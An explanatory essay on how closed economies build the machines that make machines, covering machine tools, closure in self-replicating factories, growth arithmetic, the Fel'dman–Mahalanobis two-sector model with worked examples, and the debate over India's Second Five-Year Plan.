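# Building the machines that build machines in a closed economy

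## Capital goods, closed economies and the production loop

Capital goods are the machines, buildings and equipment that people use to produce other things. Examples include a tractor on a farm, a loom in a textile mill and the mill itself. Consumer goods, such as bread and clothing, directly satisfy people's needs or wants. The same object can be either, depending on its use. A truck is a capital good when it carries parts between factories and a consumer good when a household uses it for personal trips.

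Growth in output usually requires more capital goods, which some industry has to make using capital goods of its own. Economists call the industries that do this the machine-building sector. The sector makes machines for other industries and for itself.

A country that trades can import some of its machines, but a closed economy, one that neither imports nor exports, has to make each new machine with machines it already has. The world as a whole is a closed economy, while individual countries are closed only to varying degrees. An industry run entirely by robots would also come close to being closed if it bought nothing from the human economy around it.

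### From a tractor back to the lathe

The hood of a tractor starts as a flat sheet of steel, which a press bends into shape. The press has a rigid frame, a sliding ram and a set of shafts. Press builders turn the shafts on a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge. They flatten the sliding surfaces on a milling machine, which moves a rotating cutter across the metal. Lathes, milling machines and presses are all machine tools, meaning machines that shape metal into parts, including parts for other machines. A lathe also has shafts and sliding surfaces, which its builders cut on other lathes and milling machines.

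Making the steel also requires machine tools. A blast furnace burns coke to extract iron from ore, a steel plant turns the iron into steel, and a rolling mill flattens the steel into sheet. All three contain a great deal of steel, and machine tools cut their rollers and bearings. Electric motors drive the mill, the press and the lathe. The electricity comes from a turbine, whose steel parts must be machined very precisely on tools that run on electricity.

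A doctoral dissertation on the rise and decline of great powers traces a car hood along much the same chain. Its chapter *A Theory of Economic Systems, Part 1* calls the machines at the back of the chain "reproduction machinery" because they make more of themselves and of one another. According to the chapter, such machinery is fairly recent. Early humans used hammer stones to make cutting tools but could not use one hammer stone to make another. An iron hammer can help to make another iron hammer, and the Industrial Revolution extended that property to a whole set of technologies at once.

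Lowe (1955), in *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, concluded that production must contain a loop, which he located in machine tools because they can make "other equipment as well as their own kind". Many economists had long pictured production as a straight line from land and labour through intermediate stages to the finished good, but anyone who tries to trace a tractor back to nothing but workers and raw materials finds another machine at every step. Lowe later compared machine tools to seed wheat. A farmer can eat wheat or sow it, and the harvest can grow from year to year only because wheat produces wheat.

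### Why machine tools have a special place

According to CECIMO's *Machine Tools*, a page by the European machine-tool industry's association, its members call their products "mother machines" because these machines make it possible to produce all other machines, including themselves. This production loop can exist within a single firm. Hanson writes in *Exploring mother machines*, an article in the trade magazine *Cutting Tool Engineering*, that most builders prefer to cut the parts for new machine tools on machines they built themselves, partly to test those machines and partly because customers notice.

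One objection is that machine tools are only one link in the loop. The economic historian W. Paul Strassmann wrote in the 1960s that the study of how industries supply one another "anoints none as king, not even machine tools". He was right about inputs, since a closed economy needs steel as much as it needs lathes. Chipmaking equipment is now part of the loop too, because it contains chips. The dissertation chapter accepts the objection and amends Lowe's account to say that a set of machines reproduces itself, with machine tools as one member.

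Machine tools are still special because they are used so widely. They help make looms, steel mills and turbines, whereas a loom benefits from better steel and lathes but helps make neither. Machine tools are also a large part of the cost of factories that make machines. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, estimated that metalworking machine tools, together with foundry and woodworking machinery, account for about half of all equipment spending in a new machinery plant in an industrial country, and 20 to 25% of the plant's total capital cost. A country that sets out to build machines must therefore first get machine tools, either from its own workshops or from abroad.

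### Counting what each industry needs

In the 1930s and 1940s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to measure such mutual dependence, the input-output table, which shows how much each industry uses of every other industry's product. Horowitz and Planting (2006), in *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts*, the handbook for the official American tables, compare the central table to a set of recipes. The column for bakery products, for example, lists the dollar value of the flour, eggs, yeast and other inputs that the nation's bakeries use. Analysts generally assume that the proportions hold at any scale, so 50% more bread takes 50% more of every ingredient.

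A table of this kind makes it possible to calculate the total inputs a loop requires. Suppose that a dollar of steel takes 10 cents of electricity, and a dollar of electricity takes 5 cents of steel. To deliver one dollar of steel to a customer, the steelworks needs 10 cents of electricity. The power station needs half a cent of steel to produce that electricity, the steelworks needs a twentieth of a cent of electricity to produce that steel, and so on without end. But the rounds shrink quickly, and the total comes to about $1.005 of steel and just over 10 cents of electricity. The regress that was a problem for the straight-line picture has a finite sum, provided that each round requires less than the one before.

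The recipes alone leave out most of the tractor's production loop. A press lasts for years, so national accountants treat its purchase as investment, not as an ingredient of tractors. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Describing how an economy reproduces itself requires both the recipes and these tables.

### Closure

Engineers who design machines to copy themselves use the term closure for the share of the inputs needed to reproduce a productive system that the system makes itself. A system with full closure makes all of these inputs. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the published version of a 1980 NASA summer study, examines whether a factory could handle all the materials, generate all the energy and supply all the control that its own reproduction requires. A factory that does all of this but cannot make some of its parts has partial closure,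 and those parts must come from outside. Engineers nickname these bought-in parts "vitamins", because a body needs vitamins in small amounts and cannot make them.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on work from the same summer study, cite earlier estimates that manufacturing in space could reach 90 to 96% closure. The remaining 4 to 10% would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These items are light and hard to make, so the percentage depends on whether closure is measured by weight or by value. A 100-kilogram robot with 2 kilograms of purchased electronics has 98% closure by weight. If those electronics account for a third of its cost, it has only 67% closure by value, the measure that reflects what its makers must pay.

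Closing the last gaps is difficult because each remedy can create new ones. A factory that cannot make ball bearings can add a bearing grinder, but then it must also be able to make bearing grinders. According to Freitas and Zachary, the list of parts stops growing if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part that the system did not already have, and otherwise it grows forever. This condition has the same form as the one for steel and electricity. Human industry as a whole meets it, since people and their existing machines make all the machines there are, but nobody in the NASA study knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

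A system with full closure still takes ore and sunlight from nature. It can also be part of an open economy, since a country could make all of its own machines and still export some. A closed economy, however, must either reach full closure in whatever it wants to reproduce or go without. Freitas and Zachary also distinguish whether a system can make all of its parts from whether it can make enough of them and make them fast enough. A workshop that takes a year to make one bearing has closure in bearings only in the first sense.

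### How fast a loop can grow

The simplest arithmetic of growth treats an economy as if it had one product, which people can either consume or install as capital. It needs three numbers. One is the share of output that the economy reinvests. Another is the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year. The last is wear, the fraction of the capital that wears out each year. Then

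growth rate = (reinvested share ÷ capital-output ratio) − wear.

The formula is bookkeeping. Investment adds to the stock of capital, wear subtracts from it, and output rises in step with whatever is left.

An economy with 300 units of capital that produces 100 units of output a year has a capital-output ratio of 3. If 5% of the capital wears out each year, 15 units need replacing. If people reinvest 20 units of output a year, 15 replace the worn-out capital and the other 5 increase the stock by 1.67%.

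The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity, in years, is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly growth rate, assuming that growth compounds continuously. Here it is 0.69 ÷ 0.0167, or about 41 years. The invented numbers are fairly close to the real American pattern. Binder (2026) observes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they reinvest replaces worn-out capital.

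Because wear takes the first 15 units whatever happens, growth responds steeply to any further saving.

| Reinvested share of output | Added to capital each year, after wear | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 units | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 40% | 25 units | 8.3% | 8.3 years |
| 100% | 85 units | 28.3% | 2.4 years |

Doubling the reinvested share or halving the capital-output ratio makes growth five times as fast. The bottom row is a ceiling that no economy could reach, because people have to consume some of the output. For an economy with many industries, the equivalent ceiling is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth that given production methods allow when all output goes back into production.

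The one-product formula hides a difficulty that matters a great deal in a closed economy, which is that consumer goods such as bread can't be used as machines. People may choose to consume less, but they can invest more only if machine builders can produce more. An essay in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* gives the example of the United States at war. The government had enough money for guns, aircraft and ships, but the money arrived much faster than industry could assemble "the machines-to-make-the-machines".

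Lowe's model illustrates how narrow this passage is. He divided an economy into three groups of industries. One makes consumer goods, another makes the equipment for consumer-goods industries, and a third makes the equipment that both groups of equipment makers use. If the economy above stopped growing and only replaced what wears out, then by Lowe's formulas 85 of its 100 units of output would be consumer goods, 12.75 would be equipment for making those goods, and 2.25 would be equipment for making equipment, which is where faster growth has to begin.

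In Lowe's account, consumption falls first, so the consumer-goods industries need fewer replacement machines. This frees some of the equipment makers' capacity, which they use to make more of their own machines. They can make more looms and ovens only after that. The looms left idle don't help in the meantime, because they can't make steel. The two-sector growth model that Soviet and Indian planners used starts from a similar division between equipment makers and consumer-goods industries.

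### Three ways to get a missing input

An economy or factory that lacks an input it needs to reproduce itself can make the input, buy it with exports, or receive it from an outside sponsor. Each option affects the doubling time differently.

Making the input keeps everything inside the loop, but a newcomer's machines often cost more than those of an established maker. If home-made machines cost 25% more than the ones in the example, the 20 units of yearly investment buy only what 16 did before, and 15 of those 16 replace wear. Growth drops from 1.67% to 0.33%, and the doubling time rises from 41 years to about two centuries. The effect is much smaller in an economy that reinvests 40%, where the doubling time rises from 8.3 years to about 12. The penalty may also shrink as the makers gain practice, which is the usual argument for accepting it.

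Buying from abroad avoids the penalty but brings a different limit. If imported parts make up 30% of the value of every new machine, investing 20 units requires 6 units of exports. If foreigners will take only 4, the economy can invest at most 13.3 units. That is less than the 15 that wear out, so its capital shrinks even though its people are willing to save. Economists call growth import-constrained when exports and foreign loans cannot pay for the imported machines and parts it requires. A loan postpones the problem, since the borrower must repay it out of later exports.

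A sponsor supplies goods without asking for exports in return. It may be a foreign government that gives aid, or a space agency that ships computer chips to a factory on the Moon. But its deliveries may not grow with the industry. If a sponsor sends the parts for ten new robots a year, an industry of 100 robots needs ten years to double, and the next doubling takes twenty. Growth is then linear instead of exponential, and it stops if the sponsor loses interest.

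Planners in poor countries and designers of self-copying factories have both had to ask whether an industry that reproduces itself must make everything it needs, and how much each choice would slow its growth. Making everything raises the cost of each machine, while buying from outsiders ties growth to how much they will buy from the industry or give it. Which slows an economy more depends on how much more expensive its own machines are than those it could buy, and on how much it can sell.

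## The Fel'dman–Mahalanobis model: invest first in making machines

An economy that cannot buy machines abroad must divide the ones it makes between factories that produce consumer goods and factories that produce more machines. The Fel'dman–Mahalanobis model is a simple mathematical account of that choice. In the model, the share of new machines that goes to the machine-building sector determines the economy's long-run growth rate. A larger share raises that rate but slows the growth of consumption in the early years. The Soviet engineer Fel'dman developed the model in 1928, and the Indian statistician Mahalanobis independently developed an equivalent one in 1953.

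### Fel'dman's report to the Soviet planners

Grigory Fel'dman (1884–1958) trained as an electrical engineer and worked from 1923 to 1931 at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency. In 1928 he gave a report to the Gosplan commission preparing a long-term plan for industrializing the country, and Gosplan's journal printed it in two parts. In the first part, *National Income and Its Growth* (Fel'dman 1928), he set out to find how the growth of mass consumption depends on the structure of an economy.

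Fel'dman started from Karl Marx's division of production into producers' goods and consumers' goods. He objected that it assigned spinning to one sector and weaving to the other, although both often took place in the same mill. He therefore put everything that keeps consumption at its present level into one sector, including raw materials and the replacement of worn-out equipment, and everything that adds to the stock of capital into the other. By itself, a consumer-goods sector defined this way could continue indefinitely but never grow.

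The line is clean on paper and blurred in practice, since a steelworks supplies both sectors. Fel'dman treated it as an accounting division that cuts through individual firms. His model also rests on four strong assumptions:

- The economy neither imports nor exports.
- Nobody can move a machine from one sector to the other once it is in place. Fel'dman observed that a weaving loom cannot help to build a rolling mill, and that a rolling mill cannot make cloth.
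- Capital is the only scarce input. Workers are available in any number and with any skill.
- Food and other consumer goods never limit how many people can work at making machines.

He also usually assumed that each sector produces a constant output per unit of capital and that every factory runs at full capacity.

A colleague at Gosplan discussed Fel'dman's report in print in 1930, and then it disappeared from Soviet economics for more than three decades. Ellman (2018), in *Fel'dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich*, writes that the Stalinists cut his work short. Fonseca, in *Grigorii Alexandrovich Fel'dman, 1884-1958*, states that Stalin had him shot, which is hard to reconcile with a death date of 1958, five years after Stalin died.

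### How the model reached the West and India

Evsey Domar grew up in Harbin, a largely Russian city in Manchuria, and emigrated to the United States in 1936. In the 1940s he helped found modern growth theory with a one-product model much like the arithmetic in the previous section. According to *Domar, the West and Russian economics*, a historical article on his career, he learned of Fel'dman's report only around 1952, from the Soviet specialist Gregory Grossman. Fel'dman therefore could not have inspired Domar's theory of the 1940s, contrary to what several historians have claimed. In 1950 Domar had dismissed Marx's two-sector scheme as a "stone axe", but he changed his mind after studying what Fel'dman had done with it.

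Domar's essay "A Soviet Model of Growth" (1957) restated Fel'dman's long, hard-to-follow report in rigorous form. Graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Domar taught, then made the model a standard problem in growth theory. An English translation of Fel'dman's report followed in 1964.

By then Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, the statistician who founded the Indian Statistical Institute, had published the same model in a six-page paper, *Some observations on the process of growth of national income* (1953), without knowing of Fel'dman's work. He used yearly steps where Domar used continuous time, and Domar noted the resemblance in his essay.

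### Deriving the result

Let I be the yearly output of the machine-building sector, net of replacements for worn-out equipment, and C the yearly output of consumer goods. Suppose the capital-output ratio is V in both sectors.

Planners send a share g of the new machines to the machine-building sector, whose capital therefore grows by g × I each year. Every V units of extra capital add one unit to yearly output, so machine output rises by g × I ÷ V a year. The increase is always the same fraction of machine output itself, which makes the growth exponential at the rate g/V:

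I = I0 × exp(gt/V),

where I0 is machine output at the start and t is the number of years.

The remaining machines, (1 − g) × I, go to the consumer-goods sector and raise its yearly output by (1 − g) × I ÷ V. Adding up these increases from the start to year t gives

C = C0 + ((1 − g)/g) × I0 × (exp(gt/V) − 1).

In the last term, a larger g shrinks the factor (1 − g)/g, which holds consumption down at first, but it also raises the exponent, and the faster growth eventually outweighs any fixed factor.

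If g is zero, the machine-building sector never expands, and consumption rises by the same I0 ÷ V units every year. A robot industry grows linearly in the same way if its sponsor sends the same number of parts each year. Fel'dman pointed out that the percentage rate of such growth has to fall each year.

When g is above zero, the ratio of machines to consumer goods in total output drifts toward g to (1 − g). An economy that sends 30% of its machines to machine-building ends up investing 30% of its output, and from then on the one-product formula describes it, with g as the reinvested share. The two-sector model adds the path that the investment share takes from its starting value to g.

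### A worked example

In an example economy with V = 3, 270 units of capital produce 90 units of consumer goods a year, and 30 units of capital produce 10 units of new machines. The planners compare sending 30% of new machines back into machine-building with sending 60%.

Machine output grows by 10% a year under the 30% plan, doubling in 6.9 years, and by 20% a year under the 60% plan, doubling in 3.5 years.

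| Year | Machines, 30% plan | Machines, 60% plan | Consumption, 30% plan | Consumption, 60% plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 16 | 27 | 105 | 101 |
| 9.2 | 25 | 62 | 125 | 125 |
| 15 | 45 | 201 | 171 | 217 |
| 20 | 74 | 546 | 239 | 447 |

Consumption under the 60% plan is lower at first and catches up after about 9.2 years, when both plans deliver 125 units. The gap is widest after 5.6 years, at 3.75 units, or about 3.5% of consumption under the other plan. The total shortfall over the nine years is about 22 units, roughly a quarter of one year's consumption at the start. Higher consumption later makes up for this shortfall after 12.5 years.

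Consumption never falls in either plan. The sacrifice is that it rises by less, so the model is far less harsh than the record of Soviet industrialization in the 1930s might suggest.

The time until the crossover depends only on the two shares and on V, and it is proportional to V. The starting sizes of the two sectors do not affect it, because C0 and I0 drop out when the two consumption formulas are set equal. If machine-building needed 6 units of capital for each unit of output, the crossover would come after more than 18 years.

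Raising the share further delays the gain in consumption. A 90% plan needs 13.9 years to overtake the 30% plan and 17.7 years to overtake the 60% plan. At 100%, consumption never rises. For any two shares below 100%, the higher one eventually gives more consumption, so the model can't determine a best share without a decision about how long people should wait.

### The ceiling

When every new machine goes into making machines, g equals 1 and machine output grows at its maximum rate, 1/V. In the example, this is 33% a year, which doubles output every 2.1 years. V here refers only to the machine-building sector. If consumer-goods factories needed twice as much capital for each unit of output, consumption would gain only half as much from each new machine, but the maximum growth rate, the growth rate of either plan and the crossover date would stay the same.

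Fel'dman found this limit "extraordinarily interesting" and gave a physical reason for it. The machine-building sector cannot grow by more than it makes, and its output depends on how much each unit of its capital yields. He called this yield, 1/V, the effectiveness of capital. The limit is this economy's von Neumann growth rate.

He also worked out what growth rate an economy can sustain below the ceiling. The steady rate equals the effectiveness of capital in machine-building multiplied by that sector's share of all capital. To keep growing at this rate, planners must divide new machines between the sectors in the same proportion as existing capital. The next table applies the rule with an effectiveness of 0.485 (a V of about 2.1), one of the values he used.

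| Capital in machine-building for each unit in consumer goods | Steady growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.1% | 8.6 years |
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 24.3% | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 32.3% | 2.1 years |
| No limit | 48.5% | 1.4 years |

The gains are large while the machine-building sector is small, but they fade as it grows. Fel'dman advised that there was little point in going beyond a ratio of 1 or 2.

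An economy can grow faster than its steady rate for a while by withholding new machines from the machine-building sector. In one of his examples, the effectiveness is 0.94 and the consumer-goods sector has 4.7 times as much capital as machine-building. Consumption can then rise by 20% in a year if the consumer-goods sector gets every new machine. By the following year, the ratio of the two capital stocks has risen to 5.65, and another 20% rise is possible only by using up the machine-building sector's capital. His rule implies that the economy could have sustained 20% growth indefinitely at a ratio of 3.7.

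Fel'dman wanted planners first to get more out of the machines they already had, for example by running several shifts, and only then to move capital toward machine-building, although Ellman reports that economists regard him as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy. He calculated that doubling growth from 8.1% to 16.2% would require a machine-building sector two and a half times as large, while better use of existing factories would need much less new capital.

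The comparison overstates the benefit of using factories better. Getting 8% more out of consumer-goods factories raises growth only for that year and has to be repeated every year to keep growth higher, whereas a larger machine-building sector raises growth permanently. In the report's second part, *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth*, Fel'dman calculated that Soviet output per unit of capital had risen by 30% between 1924/25 and 1927/28. The country was then bringing factories back into use after war and revolution, a gain that could not go on for long. Fel'dman thought output per unit of capital could more than double again, although his American figures showed no upward trend.

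### Mahalanobis's notation

Mahalanobis wrote λk for the share of investment that goes to the industries making capital goods and λc for the rest, so that λk + λc = 1. He wrote βk and βc for the extra yearly output that a unit of investment produces in each sector. His λk is the g used above, and each β is 1 divided by the sector's V. Katano, in *Some Characteristics of Professor Mahalanobis' Growth Model*, solves the equations and finds that investment grows at the rate λk × βk, which is g/V again. National income in year t is

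Y(t) = Y0 × {1 + α0 × [(λkβk + λcβc) ÷ λkβk] × [(1 + λkβk)^t − 1]},

where Y0 is income at the start and α0 is the share of it that the economy invests.

Growth is a little slower in yearly steps than in continuous time, because a machine built in one year adds nothing to output until the next. With V = 3 in both sectors, the 60% plan overtakes the 30% plan after about 11 years instead of 9.2.

Mahalanobis estimated βk at 0.20 and βc at between 0.35 and 1.25. Such figures, he explained in a paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, came from data on hundreds of enterprises. A βk of 0.20 means that machine-building needs 5 units of capital for each unit of output, and the crossover between the 30% and 60% plans then takes about 17 years, or more than three five-year plans. Katano points out that because βc is larger than βk, moving investment into machine-building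 also lowers the growth of total income at first.

Indian planners used the model in 1954–55 to work out the basic strategy of the country's Second Five-Year Plan. Mahalanobis later defended its accuracy by noting that it gave a national income of 188.9 billion rupees for 1965–66, against 190.0 billion from the Third Plan's industry-by-industry calculations. Both figures were forecasts, so their agreement does not show what Indian industry would produce.

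### Who does the saving?

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen saw the model before the planners had finished with it. Tinbergen (1954), in *Letter to P.C. Mahalanobis*, agreed with everything except the equation that fixes the model's central number, the division of investment. He would instead have fixed the share of income that the country saves, because that share had been fairly constant over past business cycles and had a clear economic meaning to him, while a constant division of investment had none that he could see.

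The disagreement is about what limits investment. In Tinbergen's version, people decide how much to save, and their saving determines how many machines are built. In a closed economy where machines can't be moved between sectors, the capacity to make machines limits investment, and saving has to adjust to it. The share of investment that goes to making machines, which Tinbergen found meaningless, is then a real decision about where to install equipment.

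But his worry remains, because saving still has to match the plan. Katano reports that the economists Shigeto Tsuru and Amartya Sen criticized the model for leaving out demand for what the two sectors produce. He repaired the omission by calculating how much of each extra unit of income the economy must save for the plan to work. When V is the same in both sectors, this share is g. In the worked example, people save 10% of their income at the start, and the 60% plan requires them to save 60% of every addition to it. If they save less, they will try to buy more consumer goods than the factories make. The government then has to take the difference in taxes or profits, ration goods, or let prices rise.

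### The best split over time

A plan with a constant g is easy to calculate but wasteful. In the late 1960s, growth theorists looked for the best path, using methods that the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin had developed for controlling a system over time. S. Bose solved the two-sector problem in 1968, and Partha Dasgupta published another study of it in 1969. Weitzman's *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* (1971) built on Bose's solution.

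The planners in these models add up people's satisfaction over all future years. They count later years for somewhat less, and they value an extra unit of consumption less as people grow richer. These preferences imply a desired saving rate and a steady rate of growth. Under the best policy, every new machine goes into machine-building as long as the economy saves less than the desired rate. Once the sectors reach the right proportions, planners divide new machines so that both grow together. If the economy starts with too much machine-building, all new machines go to consumer goods first.

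Suppose the desired saving rate in the example is 30%. For the first 4 years all new machines go into machine-building, whose output rises from 10 to almost 39 units while consumption stays at 90. After that everything grows by 10% a year. Consumption passes that of the constant 30% plan after 6 years, and by year 10 it is 163 units against 130. Both paths end with the same growth rate, but the two-phase path reaches it sooner.

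That sacrifice may be too great for a real government. The theory treats a year without improvement as a modest loss of satisfaction, but it leaves out elections, strikes and famines.

### What happens if machines can move

Weitzman wrote his paper to test the assumption that capital cannot change sectors. Some capital serves both sectors, since railways carry both flour and cement, and a turbine can power a shoe factory or a machine shop. An economy that redirects steel, power and transport from consumer goods to machine-building in effect moves capital between them.

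If all capital could move freely, the economy in the example could shift 60 units at once and start investing 30% of its output. Consumption would drop from 90 to 70 units, return to 90 after two and a half years, and reach 190 by year 10, compared with 163 on the best path with fixed machines. The long-run growth rate would still be 10%, and the ceiling would still be 33%. Immovable machines therefore explain why the transition takes years, but they don't affect the ceiling.

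Weitzman added a third sector, supplying the raw materials, power and transport that the other two use. He found that an economy should leave these shared inputs where they are if its saving rate is not too far below the desired one and if consumer goods do not use much of them. Otherwise it should cut consumption and idle some consumer-goods factories to speed up machine-building. He judged that real cases probably met these conditions, and concluded that the two-sector story "may not be literally true, but it probably makes a good parable".

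His numerical support for that judgment is thin, and he half admitted this by calling it casual playing with numbers. He assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls only in proportion as people get richer. On that assumption, with V = 3, planners who want to save 30% must discount the future by 23% a year, which is extremely impatient for people founding a machine industry. They would also save 30% if they discounted by about 3% a year and gave much more weight to the needs of the present, when people are poorer. In that case, his condition fails in the worked example once shared industries hold more than about 30% of the capital behind consumer goods. The best plan may therefore divert some steel and power away from consumers, and the pure two-sector model then makes the transition look slower than it has to be.

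### Labour and food

Fel'dman defended his assumption about labour by pointing to the Soviet countryside, where millions of workers had no more equipment than gloves and shovels. He thought that mass production could train peasants quickly. He also said the assumption would fail once the capital stock and its effectiveness together grew faster than the workforce and its productivity, because labour would then limit growth.

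The reserve of idle workers can run out soon. Suppose that the example economy starts with one idle worker for every employed one, and that output per worker stays the same. Under the 60% plan, total output doubles and everyone has a job after 9.7 years, only half a year after that plan overtakes the 30% plan. Under the 30% plan, the reserve lasts almost 14 years. The high-investment plan therefore produces its large gains only if the reserve is very large or if new machines also let each worker produce more.

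By 1966 Domar had come to see the neglect of labour as the model's one basic defect, because even workers in unlimited supply "had to be fed, clothed and housed". In the 60% plan, consumption rises by 44% while employment doubles. This is enough if the new workers were already eating in their villages and that food is now sent to them at the factory. If the peasants who stay behind eat it instead, nothing is left to support the people who make the machines.

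Domar found more of interest in the work of the Soviet economist Evgeni Preobrazhensky, whose central problem was the terms on which the state obtained food from peasants. In a model of that kind, consumer goods are an input, like steel. If workers have to consume at least half of output, growth cannot exceed half the ceiling, or 16.7% a year in the example, however planners divide the machines, and the doubling time rises from 2.1 to 4.2 years. The ceiling depends on the machine-building sector alone only if labour is free or done by workers that do not eat.

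### Trade

Foreign trade weakens the model's case for investing first in making machines more than any other change does. Fel'dman recognized this, and the second part of his report has a section on an economy that can trade freely. Such an economy can sell consumer goods abroad and buy machines with the money, so the capital it has inherited no longer determines how much it can invest. It only has to supply its own people adequately and find foreign buyers.

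Trade can thus substitute for moving capital between sectors. If the example economy can exchange cloth for machines at equal value, it sells 20 units of cloth, raises its investment from 10 units to 30 and grows by 10% a year from the start, exactly as if its capital could move. To keep this up, its exports must also grow by 10% a year. If foreign demand stops growing, the economy has to expand its own machine-building sector, and the argument for doing so early applies again.

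Trade can also raise the maximum growth rate. Fel'dman advised exporting whatever the country makes most efficiently and importing what it makes least efficiently. Suppose a textile mill needs 2 units of capital for each unit of yearly exports, while a machine works needs 3 for each unit of machines it makes a year. Exporting cloth in exchange for machines then takes less capital than making the machines at home, and the country's maximum growth rate rises from 33% to 50% a year.

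Fel'dman nevertheless planned for an almost closed economy, for political reasons. He argued that the Soviet Union, under "capitalist encirclement," had to industrialize as fast as it could and could not count on foreign suppliers. He added that planners should still consider the results on trade when deciding how far to develop export industries. Mahalanobis left foreign trade out of his equations, so a planner could not use them to compare a new steel mill with a new export industry.

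## India's Second Five-Year Plan and the argument over it

India's Second Five-Year Plan ran from April 1956 to March 1961 and applied the Fel'dman–Mahalanobis model to a country that was open to trade. The planners moved industrial investment toward steel, heavy machinery and other capital goods, so that India could later invest more without buying its machines abroad. Building that industry required imported equipment, and within eight months of the plan's start India had lost more than a quarter of its foreign exchange reserves. Economists had begun to argue over the plan a year before it started. They disagreed about how much Indians could save, whether food or machines were the scarcer input, and whether India could earn more from exports.

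### How the model became policy

The First Five-Year Plan (1951–56) was a list of projects with a one-product growth model attached. In that model, people save a larger share of additional income than of their existing income, so investment and growth gradually rise. In their survey of postwar work, *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis*, Bhagwati and Chakravarty (1969) judge that the model had little effect on which projects the government chose. The designers of the Second Plan started from the supply of machines instead.

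Bhagwati and Chakravarty trace the change partly to the background of Mahalanobis, a physicist by training who had just visited the socialist countries. They say he equated more investment with more capital goods, and more capital goods with more Indian production of them, leaving out the possibility of imports.

He prepared a first version in March 1955, published as Mahalanobis (1955), *Draft plan-frame for the second five-year plan 1956/57-1960/61*. The government revised it for a year and presented the finished plan to the Parliament of India (1956) on 15 May 1956. During that year, business groups fought the draft, which put Rs 34 billion of investment in the public sector and Rs 22 billion in the private sector. A member of India's upper house complained in the Rajya Sabha's *Motion re Appraisal and Prospects of Second Five Year Plan* (1958) that protests from "vested interests" had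 since made the two allocations nearly equal.

The main targets changed little between the framework and the final plan. The Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *Second Five Year Plan The Framework* (1955) proposed raising national income by 25% in five years and creating 10 to 12 million jobs, with investment of Rs 56 billion. According to Millennium Post's *Economic Planning Series*, the final plan aimed to raise income from Rs 108 billion to Rs 134.8 billion and investment from 7% to 11% of income. The planners expected each extra rupee of yearly income to require Rs 2.3 of investment, which implies total investment of about Rs 62 billion.

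### The four-sector model

The two-sector model does not include employment, so in 1955 Mahalanobis divided the consumer-goods sector into three: factories, household industry together with farming, and services such as health and education. He gave each of the resulting four sectors an output per rupee invested and an amount of capital per job. The planners had Rs 56 billion to invest and wanted to add Rs 29 billion to yearly income and create 11 million jobs.

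| Sector | Yearly output per rupee invested | Capital per job | Investment | Extra yearly income | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital goods | 0.20 | Rs 20,000 | Rs 18.7 billion | Rs 3.7 billion | 0.9 million |
| Factory-made consumer goods | 0.35 | Rs 8,750 | Rs 9.6 billion | Rs 3.4 billion | 1.1 million |
| Household industry and farming | 1.25 | Rs 2,500 | Rs 11.8 billion | Rs 14.7 billion | 4.7 million |
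| Services | 0.45 | Rs 3,750 | Rs 16.0 billion | Rs 7.2 billion | 4.3 million |

The model computes only the investment column, and the last two columns follow from it. Its three equations require the four investments to add up to the total, and the extra income and jobs to add up to their targets. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so Mahalanobis assigned one-third of all investment to capital goods before solving for the other three investments.

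The arithmetic could not have produced the one-third share, because any share from zero to about 46% meets the same two targets. With Mahalanobis's own ratios, all of these shares give Rs 29 billion of income and 11 million jobs.

| Share of investment in capital goods | Share in factory-made consumer goods | Later growth rate of investment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 2.0% | 35 years |
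| 20% | 34% | 4.0% | 17 years |
| 33% | 17% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 45% | 2% | 9.0% | 8 years |

Machine works and textile mills both yield little income and few jobs per rupee, so moving money from one to the other barely changes the five-year totals, and small increases in the other two sectors make up the difference. The share of investment going to capital goods determines growth after 1961, because in the two-sector formula investment grows at a rate equal to that share times output per rupee in the capital-goods sector. Choosing the share therefore meant deciding how long people should wait for higher consumption, and planners made that decision outside the model.

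Mahalanobis explained in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that he chose the shares so that the economy could grow by about 5% a year. Bhagwati and Chakravarty found no stated reason for the particular value and no source for the output and job ratios.

Another weakness, found by the Japanese economist Ryutaro Komiya, was that the plan-frame's allocation was far from the best its own equations allowed. In the model, household industry and farming have both the highest output per rupee and the lowest capital per job, so every rupee moved there from factories or services raises both income and employment. If all the investment left over after capital goods had gone there, the model would have predicted Rs 50 billion of extra income and almost 16 million jobs from the same total investment.

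Nobody would act on Komiya's answer, because it would mean five years without a new mill, school or clinic. Farmers would run out of land and weavers out of customers long before they had absorbed Rs 37 billion. A defender could fairly reply that Mahalanobis spread the money because he knew this. But then he based the allocation on limits he never wrote down, and the equations only dressed up a decision reached by other means. Bhagwati and Chakravarty draw that conclusion, pointing out that his institute knew the standard techniques for finding the best allocation and did not use them. The 1991 Project's short 2023 account, *P. C. Mahalanobis Creates Two- and Four-Sector Models*, describes the models as stressing balanced development across sectors, but nothing in the four-sector equations requires balance. *Planning in India* gives a more favourable assessment, arguing that no satisfactory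 planning techniques existed when India began and that its approach was among the most sophisticated of any poor country.

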